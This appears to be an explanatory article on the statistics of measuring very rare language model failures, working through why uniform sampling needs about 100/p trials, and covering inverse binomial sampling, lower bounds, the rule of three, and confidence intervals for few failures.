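# Why uniform random sampling is too expensive for measuring very rare language model failures

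## What a failure rate of one in 100,000 means and how it is sampled

A large language model is a program that generates text in reply to text. Testers usually measure its reliability with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with scoring rules, and report the share it answers correctly. Benchmarks work well while models still get a fair number of questions wrong, but on many benchmarks the best models no longer do. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) cites two models with perfect scores and a third at 99.8% on AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students. Such scores don't show how often a model will fail once millions of people use it. Testers could ask many more questions, chosen at random, but this gets expensive very quickly as failures get rarer. A model that fails once in 100,000 tries, a rate of $10^{-5}$, shows why.

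### Trials, inputs and the failure rate

A trial is one scored outcome, pass or fail. In the simplest case, a tester gives the model one input, the model generates one complete answer (an inference), and a grader decides whether that answer counts as a failure. The grader can be a person, another language model, or a short program that compares two numbers. The tester chooses what counts as a failure, such as getting a sum wrong or giving instructions for a weapon instead of refusing.

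Some trials take several inferences. Kim and colleagues had each model answer the same question K times, with K between 4 and 24, and scored only the most common answer, counting ties as failures. This majority vote filters out slips that occur on one attempt and not on the next. With K = 16, one trial takes 16 inferences. (Their own tallies of "inferences" count each vote once, whatever K is, so a tally of a million at K = 16 would mean 16 million answers if the model generated every one afresh.)

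The failure rate a tester measures depends on where the inputs come from. Kim and colleagues used templates, which are school mathematics problems with blanks in them. One template asks for the combined length of several remoras, small fish that cling to bigger ones, as a percentage of the length of the large fish they are attached to. Filling the blanks with different names, species and numbers gives about 100,000 distinct questions per template. A distribution of inputs assigns each question a probability of appearing in the test. The uniform distribution gives them all the same probability, here about one in 100,000.

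Chance also enters through the model. It writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and it normally picks each token at random, choosing likelier ones more often. The same question can therefore get a right answer once and a wrong one the next time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters for safety by putting 313 harmful requests to five openly available models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B always picked the likeliest token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it picked tokens at random and answered each request 10,000 times, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share rose from 1.6% to 63.9%. Another language model graded the answers, and even occasional grading errors would raise these percentages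 over 10,000 answers, but the gap is still far too wide to ignore, so one answer per request is weak evidence of what the model will do when asked thousands of times.

The failure rate, p, averages over both kinds of chance. Write $P(z)$ for the probability of drawing input $z$, and $q(z)$ for the probability that a trial on that input ends in failure. Then

$$p = \sum_z P(z)\,q(z).$$

Angell and colleagues study $q(z)$ for one request at a time and call it query risk. Kim and colleagues study the whole sum, with $P(z)$ uniform over a template.

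Because p is an average, models that fail in very different ways can have the same p. Suppose a test set has 100,000 questions. One model always gets the same question wrong and the rest right. Another has a one in 100,000 chance of getting any given question wrong. Both have a failure rate of $10^{-5}$. A developer could repair the first model by finding the question it fails on, but the second model's failures aren't tied to any particular question.

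The failure rate p is also meaningful only for a specified distribution of inputs. One template is about a juggler, some of whose golf balls are blue, and about 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b-low (a small OpenAI model, set to reason briefly) came when the blue fraction was 2/7. Excluding those questions would lower the failure rate, and asking only those questions would raise it well above the template's average, without any change to the model. Angell and colleagues found that rephrasing a request, with no attempt to trick the model, could also shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

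### Uniform sampling, step by step

The most direct way to measure p is uniform sampling, which statisticians also call naive or plain Monte Carlo:

1. Fix the set of inputs and the rule for grading.
2. Draw one input, giving every member of the set the same chance and ignoring all earlier draws, so that a question can come up twice.
3. Run the model on it afresh, once or K times depending on how the tester has defined a trial.
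4. Grade the outcome and write down 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass.
5. Repeat until there are n trials, add up the ones and divide by n.

The result is the estimate, usually written $\hat p$. Twelve failures in a million trials give $\hat p = 0.000012$, or 1.2 in 100,000.

Uniform sampling also works when some inputs matter more than others. A company that wants the failure rate over its real traffic can draw uniformly from a log of messages. A question that users ask a thousand times a day appears a thousand times in that day's log, so it counts a thousand times as much in the estimate as a question asked once.

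The advantage of uniform sampling is that its estimate of the failure rate p is unbiased, meaning that the average estimate over many repeated runs converges to p. Each trial scores 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its mean score is p, and the average of n such scores has the same mean. This holds whether the failures cluster on a few inputs or spread over all of them, and the tester doesn't need to know why the model fails. However, the estimate is unbiased only if the draws follow the stated distribution and the grader is correct.

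This is why people who propose methods that need less compute still check them against uniform sampling. Angell and colleagues compared theirs with 10,000 plain samples per request. Kim and colleagues used the average of a billion uniform draws, resampled from stored answers, as their reference rate.

### Failures per million and per day

Engineers often express reliability as a number of nines. Three nines means 99.9% of trials pass, and five nines means 99.999%. Both round to 100%, but over a million queries, three nines leaves 1,000 failures and five nines leaves 10. Kim and colleagues describe this gap as an order of magnitude, but by their own figures it is a factor of 100, or two orders of magnitude.

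They also give an example from a deployed product. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2-Thinking produced no violation in 99.9441% of cases on its internal safety benchmarks, which means 559 violations per million cases. This rate applies to queries like those in the benchmarks. Ordinary users send a different mix, so the rate among their messages could be higher or lower.

A million queries is a small number for a large chatbot. The newest published daily total appears to be about three billion messages to ChatGPT, which Khaberni's *ChatGPT يتلقى 3 مليارات رسالة يومياً* (2026) relayed from the New York Post in September 2026. OpenAI had already given that figure in August 2025, according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *ChatGPT Nears 700 Million Weekly Users, Up 4x From Last Year*. At a failure rate of $10^{-5}$, three billion messages a day produce 30,000 daily failures, or about one every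 three seconds. At three nines, a failure rate of $10^{-3}$, they would produce three million.

Other estimates of the daily volume differ somewhat, but they still imply tens of thousands of failures a day. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* gives the lower figure of 2.5 billion for mid-2025, which would mean 25,000 failures a day. Today's volume is probably above three billion. ChatGPT had close to 700 million weekly users when OpenAI gave that number, and CTV News' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* reports that the company had passed a billion by the end of July 2026. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* also found that users sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start. If a billion users each sent as many messages as the average user did in 2025, the total would be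 about 4.3 billion a day, and a failure rate of $10^{-5}$ would mean about 43,000 failures.

These products are correct only if $10^{-5}$ is the rate over the messages people send. A rate measured on fish and remoras does not carry over to those messages. The count also doesn't measure how bad each failure is. Thirty thousand usable answers to requests for help with a weapon would be an emergency, unlike the same number of arithmetic mistakes in homework.

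Angell and colleagues calculate that even a one-in-a-million chance of harm per query will produce an average of one harmful output a day in a service that handles a million queries a day. The chance of at least one on any particular day is about 63%, because some days have more than one and others have none.

### What a 1,000-question benchmark shows

If a model with p = $10^{-5}$ takes a benchmark of 1,000 questions drawn at random, the probability that it passes every one is $0.99999^{1000}$, or 99.0%, and the estimated failure rate is then zero. In nearly all the remaining cases the model fails exactly once, and the estimate is one in 1,000, a hundred times too high. No single test of this length can give the right answer, because its scores move in steps of 0.1% and the true rate is a hundredth of one step. The estimate is still unbiased, because the zeros and the overestimates average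 out to $10^{-5}$ over a great many tests.

Random sampling can fail to distinguish models even when their failure rates are well above one in 100,000. On the remora template, with a majority vote over 16 answers, Kim and colleagues estimated failure rates of 0.0254% for gpt-oss-20b-low, 0.0328% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and 0.0614% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a small model specialised in mathematics. The worst fails about 2.4 times as often as the best. Yet on 1,000 random questions from that template, the three would get perfect scores with probabilities of about 78%, 72% and 54%. In roughly three tests out of ten, all of them would score 100% and the results would show no difference between them.

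### Sampling error and the cost of a trial

A longer run makes the estimate more accurate, and the improvement can be measured with the standard error, the typical distance between an estimate and the true value that chance alone produces. Suppose a tester runs a million trials on the model with p = $10^{-5}$. The expected number of failures is 10, but one run may produce 7 and the next 13, even with the same model and pool of questions. About 96% of such runs would produce between 4 and 16 failures. The count is typically off by about 3, so the standard error of the estimated failure rate is about 3 in a million.

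Dividing the standard error by the failure rate gives the relative standard error, which is more useful for rare failures. Here it is about 32%. A standard error of 3 in a million would be negligible for a model that fails once in 100 trials, but it is about a third of a failure rate of one in 100,000. Reducing the relative standard error to 10% would take about ten million trials.

Testers usually report a confidence interval along with the estimate. This is a range computed from the results by a method that would capture the true rate in a stated share of repeated experiments, often 95% or 99%. The percentage applies to the method over many experiments rather than to any single interval. Kim and colleagues checked their 99% intervals by drawing 100 separate sets of trials for each sample size, computing an interval from each set and counting how many contained the reference rate. They reported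 only the settings where that share came within one percentage point of 99%.

Every trial also takes money or computing time, and recent models require more per trial. Many of them generate a reasoning trace before they answer, and this working text can be far longer than the answer. Providers charge by the token and bill the trace as output, so a question with a one-number answer may cost as much as a long essay. Majority voting adds to the expense because ten million trials at K = 16 require 160 million inferences.

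Kim and colleagues call uniform sampling at this scale "computationally infeasible", and limits on computing show in their own experiments. They were a university group, and they chose three fairly small models because of those limits. They stored between 16 and 40 answers to each question, depending on the model, and drew from these at random for each trial instead of generating new ones. They therefore judged feasibility by the computing they had, and a company that already answers billions of messages a day has far more.

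## How the target standard error sets the number of trials

The length of a uniform test depends on two quantities: the failure rate and the standard error the tester is willing to accept.

### The standard error of a pass-or-fail trial

Let $X$ be the score of one trial, 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. Statisticians call this a Bernoulli variable. Its mean is p. Its variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is

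$$\operatorname{Var}(X) = E[X^2] - (E[X])^2 = p - p^2 = p(1-p).$$

The middle step works because 0 and 1 are their own squares, so $X^2$ has the same mean as $X$.

The estimate $\hat p$ is the sum of n such scores divided by n. Variances of independent scores add up, so the sum has variance $np(1-p)$. Dividing a quantity by n divides its variance by $n^2$, which leaves $p(1-p)/n$ for the estimate. The standard error is the square root of that:

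$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

If ε is the standard error the tester wants, setting SE = ε and solving for n gives

$$n = \frac{p(1-p)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

Kim and colleagues work through the case of $p = 10^{-5}$ and $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$:

$$n = \frac{10^{-5} \times 0.99999}{(10^{-6})^2} = 9{,}999{,}900 \approx 10^7.$$

The factor $1-p$ changes the answer by 100 trials in ten million, so for rare failures it can be dropped.

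The formula depends on the model only through p, so it gives ten million trials whether the failures all come from one question or are spread evenly over 100,000, as long as each trial draws its question independently. Suppose a tester instead draws 10,000 questions and asks each one 1,000 times. If all the failures come from one question that the model always fails, the tester has about a 10% chance of drawing it. The estimate will most likely be zero, but if they do draw that question, it will usually be ten times too high. The ten million answers then give no more precision than 10,000 independent trials.

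### Relative error and the number of failures

The target of one in a million in this example is a tenth of the failure rate. Writing r for the relative standard error, so that $\varepsilon = rp$, turns the formula into

$$n = \frac{1-p}{p\,r^2} \approx \frac{1}{p\,r^2}.$$

Multiplying both sides by p gives the expected number of failures, $np \approx 1/r^2$, which does not depend on p. A tester who wants 10% precision should expect to collect 100 failures, whether failures occur once in a thousand trials or once in a million. This is because a count of rare events typically varies by about its own square root. A count of 100 failures has an uncertainty of about 10, or 10%, and a count of 10,000 has an uncertainty of about 100, or 1%.

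| Failure rate p | r = 50% (4 failures expected) | r = 10% (100 failures expected) | r = 1% (10,000 failures expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-3}$ | 4,000 | 100,000 | 10 million |
| $10^{-4}$ | 40,000 | 1 million | 100 million |
| $10^{-5}$ | 400,000 | 10 million | 1 billion |
| $10^{-6}$ | 4 million | 100 million | 10 billion |

Each extra nine of reliability multiplies the number of trials by ten. Each extra digit of precision multiplies it by a hundred.

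Communications engineers meet the same problem when they simulate error-correcting codes, where a decoder may get only one message in many millions wrong. *Minimum-Variance Importance-Sampling Bernoulli Estimator for Fast Simulation of Linear Block Codes* (2013) gives the same rule of about 100/p samples for a 10% relative error. For language models, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes naive sampling as computationally infeasible for probabilities between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-9}$. Estimating those probabilities with a 10% relative error would take between ten million and 100 billion trials.

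The 50% column is useful only for estimating the failure rate's order of magnitude. A run with four expected failures will have none about 2% of the time and one to eight about 96% of the time, so the estimate can easily be a quarter of the true rate or twice it.

With a 10% standard error, the estimate misses the true rate by more than 10% about a third of the time, and a 95% confidence interval extends roughly 20% to either side. A tester who takes "10% precision" to mean 95% confidence of landing within 10% of the true rate needs a standard error of about 5.1%. That takes about 384 failures, or 38 million trials at $p = 10^{-5}$, nearly four times as many as a 10% standard error requires.

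How much precision a tester needs depends on the decision. The two closest models on the remora template are gpt-oss-20b-low, with a failure rate of 0.0254%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with 0.0328%. When a tester compares two separate runs of n trials, the variances add, so the standard error of the gap is about $\sqrt{(p_1+p_2)/n}$. For the true gap to be twice that, each model needs about 425,000 trials. If the better model failed once in 100,000 trials and the ratio between the two stayed the same, each would need about 11 million. The ten-million figure is therefore roughly what it takes to tell apart two models whose failure rates are near one in 100,000 and differ by 29%.

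### Why a fixed absolute error misleads

For a fixed target standard error ε, the formula $n = p(1-p)/\varepsilon^2$ gives fewer trials as failures become rarer, which seems to contradict the argument so far. If ε is one in a million, the test needs about a billion trials at a failure rate of $p = 10^{-3}$, ten million at $10^{-5}$, and only 100,000 at $10^{-7}$.

The arithmetic is right because scores that are nearly all zero vary little, so their average reaches the target standard error in few trials. But the 100,000 trials at $p = 10^{-7}$ produce no failures 99% of the time, and the estimate is then zero. That is within one in a million of the true rate, yet it doesn't help a tester who wants to know whether the rate is $10^{-7}$, $10^{-8}$ or smaller.

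Rarer failures require more trials only because a useful ε has to shrink along with p. If p and ε both fall tenfold, the numerator of the formula falls by a factor of 10 and the denominator by a factor of 100, so n rises tenfold.

Statisticians have made this point about small probabilities. *Inverse Sampling for Nonasymptotic Sequential Estimation of Bounded Variable Means* (2007) notes that an estimate of a small mean with low absolute error typically has high relative error. *Optimal Monte Carlo integration with fixed relative precision* (Gajek, Niemiro and Pokarowski, 2013) goes further and calls the absolute error meaningless when the quantity's order of magnitude is unknown.

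Absolute precision is enough for some purposes. In a service that handles three billion messages a day, a standard error of one in a million corresponds to 3,000 failures a day, whether the failure rate is $10^{-3}$ or $10^{-6}$. A company deciding how many people to hire to deal with complaints might reasonably care about that number and not about the ratio of the standard error to the failure rate. Absolute precision is also enough for a tester who only wants to show that the rate is below some limit, which a run with no failures can sometimes do. But comparing two very reliable models, or checking whether a repair has halved the failure rate, requires relative precision.

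### Planning a run when the failure rate is unknown

The formula for n contains p, the quantity the test is meant to find. A tester can plan for the lowest plausible rate, but this can lead to far more trials than needed. A tester who assumes only that p is at least $10^{-6}$ has to schedule 100 million trials for 10% precision. If the rate is really $10^{-4}$, one million would have been enough.

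Gajek and colleagues prove that no fixed number of trials works without a lower limit on p. This is because, whatever n the tester picks, p could be far below 1/n, and the run would then almost always contain only passes.

#### A pilot run

A short pilot run gives a rough value of p for planning the main run. Suppose a million pilot trials produce 12 failures. The estimated rate is $1.2 \times 10^{-5}$, and 100 failures at that rate should take about 8.3 million trials. But the pilot estimate has a relative standard error of $1/\sqrt{12}$, or 29%. If the true rate is $0.9 \times 10^{-5}$, the main run will collect about 75 failures and have a relative standard error of 11.5% instead of 10%. The larger error is usually tolerable, and the tester can extend the run to reduce it.

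Dagum, Karp, Luby and Ross turned a two-stage plan of this kind into a procedure with guaranteed accuracy in *An optimal algorithm for Monte Carlo estimation* (2000). As Mnih describes it in *Efficient Stopping Rules* (2008), the procedure starts with a pilot run that estimates the mean to a relative accuracy equal to the square root of the final target, or to 50% if that is stricter. The failure counts that follow leave aside the safety factors that the guarantee requires. For a final accuracy of 10%, the pilot aims for about 32% and needs about 10 failures, while the main run needs 100. For a final accuracy of 1%, the pilot aims for 10% and needs about 100 failures, while the main run needs 10,000. The pilot therefore needs far fewer trials than the main run, and the main run can reuse the pilot's trials.

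#### Waiting for a fixed number of failures

The other approach is to fix the number of failures, k, in advance, sample until the k-th failure, and record the number of trials, N. Statisticians call this inverse binomial sampling, and J. B. S. Haldane discussed it in 1945.

A tester who samples until k failures occur can set the relative precision by choosing k, without knowing the failure rate p. Huber (2022) sets out the calculation in *Tight relative estimation in the mean of Bernoulli random variables*. The wait for one failure has a mean of 1/p trials and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-p}/p$, which is almost equal to the mean when p is small. The total number of trials, N, is the sum of k independent waits, so its mean is k/p and its standard deviation is about $\sqrt{k}/p$. The run therefore gets longer as p falls, but its relative spread stays at about $1/\sqrt{k}$ for any small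 p.

The obvious estimate, k/N, comes out slightly too high on average, because the run always ends on a failure. With k = 100 the excess is only about 1%. With k = 1 it is serious. A tester who stops at the first failure and reports 1/N will, at a true rate of $10^{-5}$, report a rate that is on average 11.5 times too high. Mendo and Hernando (2008), in *Estimation of a probability with optimum guaranteed confidence in inverse binomial sampling*, give the standard correction,

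$$\hat p = \frac{k-1}{N-1},$$

which is unbiased. For k of at least 3, its mean squared error, divided by $p^2$, is below $1/(k-2)$ for every p. Waiting for 102 failures therefore guarantees a relative standard error of 10% or better. The run takes 102,000 trials on average if the rate is $10^{-3}$ and 10.2 million if it is $10^{-5}$.

Less precise estimates need far fewer trials. Mendo and Hernando show that, with a slightly different correction, waiting for 17 failures gives 90% confidence that the estimate is within a factor of 1.5 of the true rate. No estimate based on waiting for fewer failures can guarantee this. At $p = 10^{-5}$, 17 failures take 1.7 million trials on average. Ten failures, or about a million trials, give 95% confidence of being within a factor of 1.9, which would be precise enough for many safety decisions.

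For stricter guarantees, *An unbiased estimate for the probability of heads on a coin* (Huber, 2013) modifies the method so that the relative error has exactly the same distribution at every failure rate. Each trial adds a random amount, drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1, to a running total. The estimate is k − 1 divided by the total at the k-th failure. The tester can then calculate the required k exactly. Being within 10% of the true rate with 95% confidence requires 388 failures, or 38.8 million trials on average at $p = 10^{-5}$.

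Not knowing p in advance adds few trials. In Huber's comparison at a failure rate of 1%, the method takes 38,500 trials on average, while the shortest fixed run that meets the same guarantee, chosen with p already known, takes 37,550. *Estimation of a Probability with Guaranteed Normalized Mean Absolute Error* (2009) reaches a similar conclusion for a different measure of error.

The drawback of sampling until 102 failures appear is that the number of trials has no upper limit. If a tester expects a failure rate of $10^{-5}$ but the true rate is $10^{-8}$, collecting 102 failures would take about ten billion trials, and if the model never fails, the run never ends. In practice the tester has to set a maximum number of trials, and a run that reaches it with only a handful of failures needs a different kind of analysis.

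Some testers may prefer to recompute the standard error during the test and stop once it is below the target. For a relative target, this is nearly the same as waiting for a fixed number of failures, because the estimated relative standard error after S failures is about $1/\sqrt{S}$, which reaches 10% at the hundredth failure. The rule does not work for an absolute target, because the estimated failure rate and its estimated standard error are both zero until the first failure, so the test would stop immediately.

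### The lower bound for pass-or-fail sampling

Dagum, Karp, Luby and Ross proved that no procedure can reduce the number of trials needed for a given precision by more than a constant factor, even if it stops at better moments or combines the scores differently.

Their theorem covers any procedure that draws independent scores between 0 and 1, decides after each one whether to continue, and finally reports an estimate. The estimate must fall within a relative margin m of the true mean with probability greater than 1 − δ, for every possible distribution of scores with a positive mean. In the form that Mnih gives, the expected number of draws satisfies

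$$E[N] \;\ge\; c\,\frac{\max(\sigma^2,\; m\mu)}{m^2\mu^2}\,\ln\frac{2}{\delta},$$

where μ is the mean of the scores, σ² is their variance, and c is a constant that is the same for all procedures and distributions. For pass-or-fail scores μ = p and σ² = p(1 − p), so when failures are rare the bound becomes approximately

$$E[N] \;\ge\; \frac{c}{p\,m^2}\,\ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

This has the same dependence on p and on precision as plain uniform sampling.

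The theorem holds only if the procedure must work for every distribution, because a procedure that always reports $10^{-5}$ without running the model is perfectly accurate for a model whose failure rate is $10^{-5}$. The theorem rules out procedures that use few trials and are also accurate for other models.

#### Why the bound holds

The proof compares estimating a rate with telling two nearby rates apart. Huber gives a version for pass-or-fail draws. Suppose a model's failure rate is either $1 \times 10^{-5}$ or $0.826 \times 10^{-5}$, which is smaller by a factor of $1.1^2$. An estimate within a factor of 1.1 of the truth will lie above $0.909 \times 10^{-5}$ if the rate is the higher one and below it if the rate is the lower one. The estimate is therefore enough to tell the two rates apart, so estimating must take at least as many trials as telling them apart.

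Each trial provides evidence about which rate is correct, measured by how much likelier its outcome is under one rate than under the other. On a logarithmic scale, evidence from independent trials adds up:

- A failure is 1.21 times as likely under the higher rate. It adds ln 1.21, or about 0.191, in favour of that rate.
- A pass is very slightly likelier under the lower rate. It subtracts about 0.0000017.

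If the higher rate is correct, 100,000 trials contain one failure on average. The failure adds 0.191 and the 99,999 passes subtract 0.174, so the net gain is only 0.017.

Abraham Wald found the test that makes such a choice with the fewest trials on average. It adds up the evidence until the total crosses one of two thresholds. For a 5% chance of error in each direction, the total has to reach about 2.65 on average when the higher rate is true. The total grows by an average of 0.017 per 100,000 trials, so this takes about 15.5 million trials. An estimator that comes within a factor of 1.1 of the true rate with 95% confidence, at either rate, needs at least that many. Waiting for 388 failures takes 38.8 million trials, so by this argument a better estimator could reduce the number of trials by at most a factor of 2.5.

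The same calculation explains the general formula. For a small margin m, the net evidence from one trial is about $2m^2p$. It is proportional to p because almost all trials are passes, which carry very little evidence. It is proportional to $m^2$ because the two rates get closer together as the margin shrinks, so the evidence from a failure and from the passes around it nearly cancels.

#### How close plain sampling comes

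Gajek and colleagues close most of the remaining gap. They consider procedures that keep the relative root-mean-square error at or below r for every failure rate. For an unbiased estimate this is the same as the relative standard error. They prove that, as p goes to zero, the largest values of $p\,E[N]$ cannot stay below

$$\frac{1-r^2}{r^2}.$$

There are arbitrarily small failure rates at which the procedure requires about that many failures on average. At r = 10%, the limit is 99 failures and the simple formula gives 100. At r = 1%, they are 9,999 and 10,000. The difference is noticeable only for rough estimates, such as r = 50%, where the limit is 3 and the formula gives 4. A tester who sees only passes and failures and has no prior knowledge of the rate therefore has almost nothing to gain from a better algorithm.

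### Information that escapes the bound

The bound assumes that the tester uses only whether each trial failed, but with a language model the tester usually knows more about each trial.

The tester knows which input produced each failure. If failures cluster on certain inputs, the tester can sample those inputs more often and correct for the oversampling. Kim and colleagues reduced the number of trials they needed this way. These draws no longer come from the original distribution, so the bound for pass-or-fail draws doesn't apply to them.

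A tester who knew the exact failure probability $q(z)$ of each input drawn could use it in place of the pass-or-fail score. These probabilities still average p, but they may vary much less than the raw outcomes. If a model has the same one in 100,000 chance of failing on every question, they don't vary at all, and σ² is zero. The theorem's minimum number of trials then falls from the order of $1/(pm^2)$ to the order of $1/(pm)$, which is ten times lower for a margin of 10%. It doesn't fall to a single trial, because the tester doesn't know in advance that the scores are all the same. If a model always fails one question and passes the rest, $q(z)$ is always 0 or 1, so the finer score doesn't help.

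Testers usually can't compute $q(z)$ exactly, because they would have to add up the probabilities of every failing answer the model might write. But a language model assigns an explicit probability to each token, and testers with access to those probabilities can sometimes add up the failing answers that contribute most. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) does this for memorised text, where the failure is that the model continues a passage with a near-copy of its training data. In one example, a search through likely continuations proved that the probability was at least about 0.01, using about as much compute as 20 ordinary samples. That lower limit was 89.4% of the estimate from 10,000 samples, while 20 ordinary samples produced no near-copies. The search gives only a lower limit because it can miss failing answers,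 but uniform sampling can't produce a comparable result with that much compute.

Token probabilities also help when the event is spread over many different texts. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) estimates how often particular strings appear in a model's output. For half of the strings it could compare reliably, its method matched the variance of plain sampling with at most 0.8% of the computing. The savings were largest for rare strings, and the method needed more computing than plain sampling for some common ones.

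A tester who can run the model on their own machines has further options. Liu, Didier and colleagues (*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, 2026) use the model's internal activity partway through an answer to judge whether a failure is becoming more likely, and devote more of the sampling to answers where it is. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, 2026) alter the model's weights to make the failure more common, sample from the altered model, and use both models' token probabilities to estimate the original model's failure rate. They tested this on events as rare as $10^{-9}$, for which plain sampling would need about 100 billion trials to reach a relative standard error of 10%.

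An outside tester who can only send questions to a company's model and read the replies may not have access to its token probabilities, internal activity or weights. The tester can still choose the questions and record which ones fail. But if the tester finds no pattern in the failures, the only information left is the passes and failures themselves, and the measurement takes the full $1/(pr^2)$ trials.

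## What a run with few or no failures can show

Ten million trials are enough to estimate a failure rate of $10^{-5}$ to within about 10%, but many decisions don't require an estimate. A company that has promised fewer than one failure in 100,000 only needs to know that the rate is below that limit, which can take as few as 300,000 trials. Someone choosing between two models needs to know which one fails less often. If one fails once in 100,000 trials and the other twice, telling them apart takes about 2.4 million trials per model.

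### Showing that the rate is below a limit

Suppose a model passes n trials in a row. If its failure rate is p, the probability of such a run is $(1-p)^n$. The tester looks for the rate at which this probability is exactly 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05.$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small p, $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a model gets through n trials without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 3/n, because a model with a higher rate would do this less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Showing that the rate is below $10^{-5}$ takes about 300,000 trials without a failure. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6 and the run takes about 460,000 trials.

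A tester can also plan for a few failures. If the plan allows one, the probability of passing is the chance of no failures plus the chance of exactly one:

$$(1-p)^n + np(1-p)^{n-1} = 0.05.$$

The solution is $np \approx 4.74$, which means about 474,000 trials at the same limit. The table gives the number of trials needed for other numbers of allowed failures, and the chance that the test rejects a model whose failure rate is below the limit.

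| Failures allowed | Trials for a limit of $10^{-5}$ at 95% confidence | Chance of rejecting a model at $10^{-6}$ | Chance of rejecting a model at $5 \times 10^{-6}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 | 26% | 78% |
| 1 | 474,000 | 8% | 69% |
| 2 | 630,000 | 3% | 61% |
| 5 | 1.05 million | 0.1% | 43% |

A model can often fail the shortest test even when its failure rate is below the limit. A model whose failure rate is a tenth of the limit still fails the test about a quarter of the time, and one whose rate is half the limit fails the test more than half the time. A developer who expects a rate only slightly below the limit should therefore plan a much longer run.

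Before starting, the tester has to choose how many failures to allow. Suppose a tester plans for no failures, sees one, and extends the run to 474,000 trials in the hope of seeing no more. A model whose true rate is exactly $10^{-5}$ can then pass with either no failures in the original run or one in the extended run, so its chance of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%. Further extensions would raise it again.

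### Confidence intervals when failures are few

The usual 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, with the estimated rate used in place of p in the standard error formula. This relies on the normal approximation, which treats the number of failures as following a symmetric bell curve. The approximation works well for a hundred failures but badly for three, because the count can't fall below zero but can reach seven or eight.

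With no failures, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0 to 0, as if testing had proved that the model never fails. With one, two or three failures, the lower end of the interval is negative. At $p = 10^{-5}$ and 300,000 trials, about 20% of runs have zero or one failure, and in all of them the whole interval lies below the true rate. The nominal 95% interval therefore contains the true rate only about 80% of the time, and nearly all of its misses make the model look safer than it is. At a million trials, it still contains the true rate only about 93% of the time.

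Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured the same problem on small benchmarks. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation for large samples.) They simulated models with accuracies spread evenly between 0 and 100% and gave them tests of 3 to 100 questions. On the 100-question tests, the 95% normal intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. Thousands of questions, which they consider enough for the approximation, are too few when failures are rare. Most of their simulated models had plenty of both passes and failures. For a very reliable model, the accuracy of the approximation depends on the number of failures, and even 300,000 trials may produce only three.

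Clopper and Pearson published an exact alternative in 1934. It uses the true distribution of the count instead of a bell curve. For a 95% interval after x failures in n trials:

- The upper end is the rate at which x or fewer failures would occur 2.5% of the time.
- The lower end is the rate at which x or more failures would occur 2.5% of the time. If x is zero, the lower end is zero.

An interval built this way contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is. The next table compares it with the normal interval and the interval Wilson proposed in 1927, all in failures per million. Wilson's interval contains every rate within 1.96 standard errors of the estimate, where the standard error is calculated from that rate instead of the estimate.

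| Failures in a million trials | Normal | Clopper-Pearson | Wilson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 3.7 | 0 to 3.8 |
| 1 | −1.0 to 3.0 | 0.03 to 5.6 | 0.2 to 5.7 |
| 3 | −0.4 to 6.4 | 0.6 to 8.8 | 1.0 to 8.8 |
| 12 | 5.2 to 18.8 | 6.2 to 21.0 | 6.9 to 21.0 |

Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson's interval, or a Bayesian one that initially treats every accuracy as equally likely, because the exact interval tends to be wider than necessary. For rare failures, the intervals hardly differ in their upper limits on the failure rate, which are the limits that matter for safety.

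After a million trials with no failures, the upper end of the exact two-sided 95% interval is 3.7 per million, while the rule of three gives 3.0. They differ because the two-sided interval allows 2.5% error at each end, while the rule of three allows the full 5% at the upper end. A two-sided 99% interval allows 0.5% at the upper end, so $(1-p)^n = 0.005$, or $p \approx 5.3/n$. Kim and colleagues found no failures in a million trials for several combinations of model and template, and they report an interval of 0 to $5.30 \times 10^{-6}$, which matches this formula. They drew those trials from stored answers, so the interval doesn't account for mistakes that new answers might contain but the stored ones happen to lack.

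### Telling two models apart

Comparing two models takes more trials than bounding one, because both counts vary by chance. Testers usually set two error rates in advance. The significance level, often 5%, is the chance of announcing a difference between two equally reliable models. The power, often 80%, is the chance of detecting a real difference of a stated size. For rare failures and separate runs of n trials per model, the required number is about

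$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(p_1+p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2},$$

where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level and 0.84 to the 80% power. For rates of $10^{-5}$ and $2 \times 10^{-5}$ this gives 2.4 million trials per model. On average the better model would fail about 24 times and the worse one 47 times. The gap of 23 or 24 failures has a standard error of about 8.4, the square root of the 71 failures in total, so it is 2.8 standard errors wide, which is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84.

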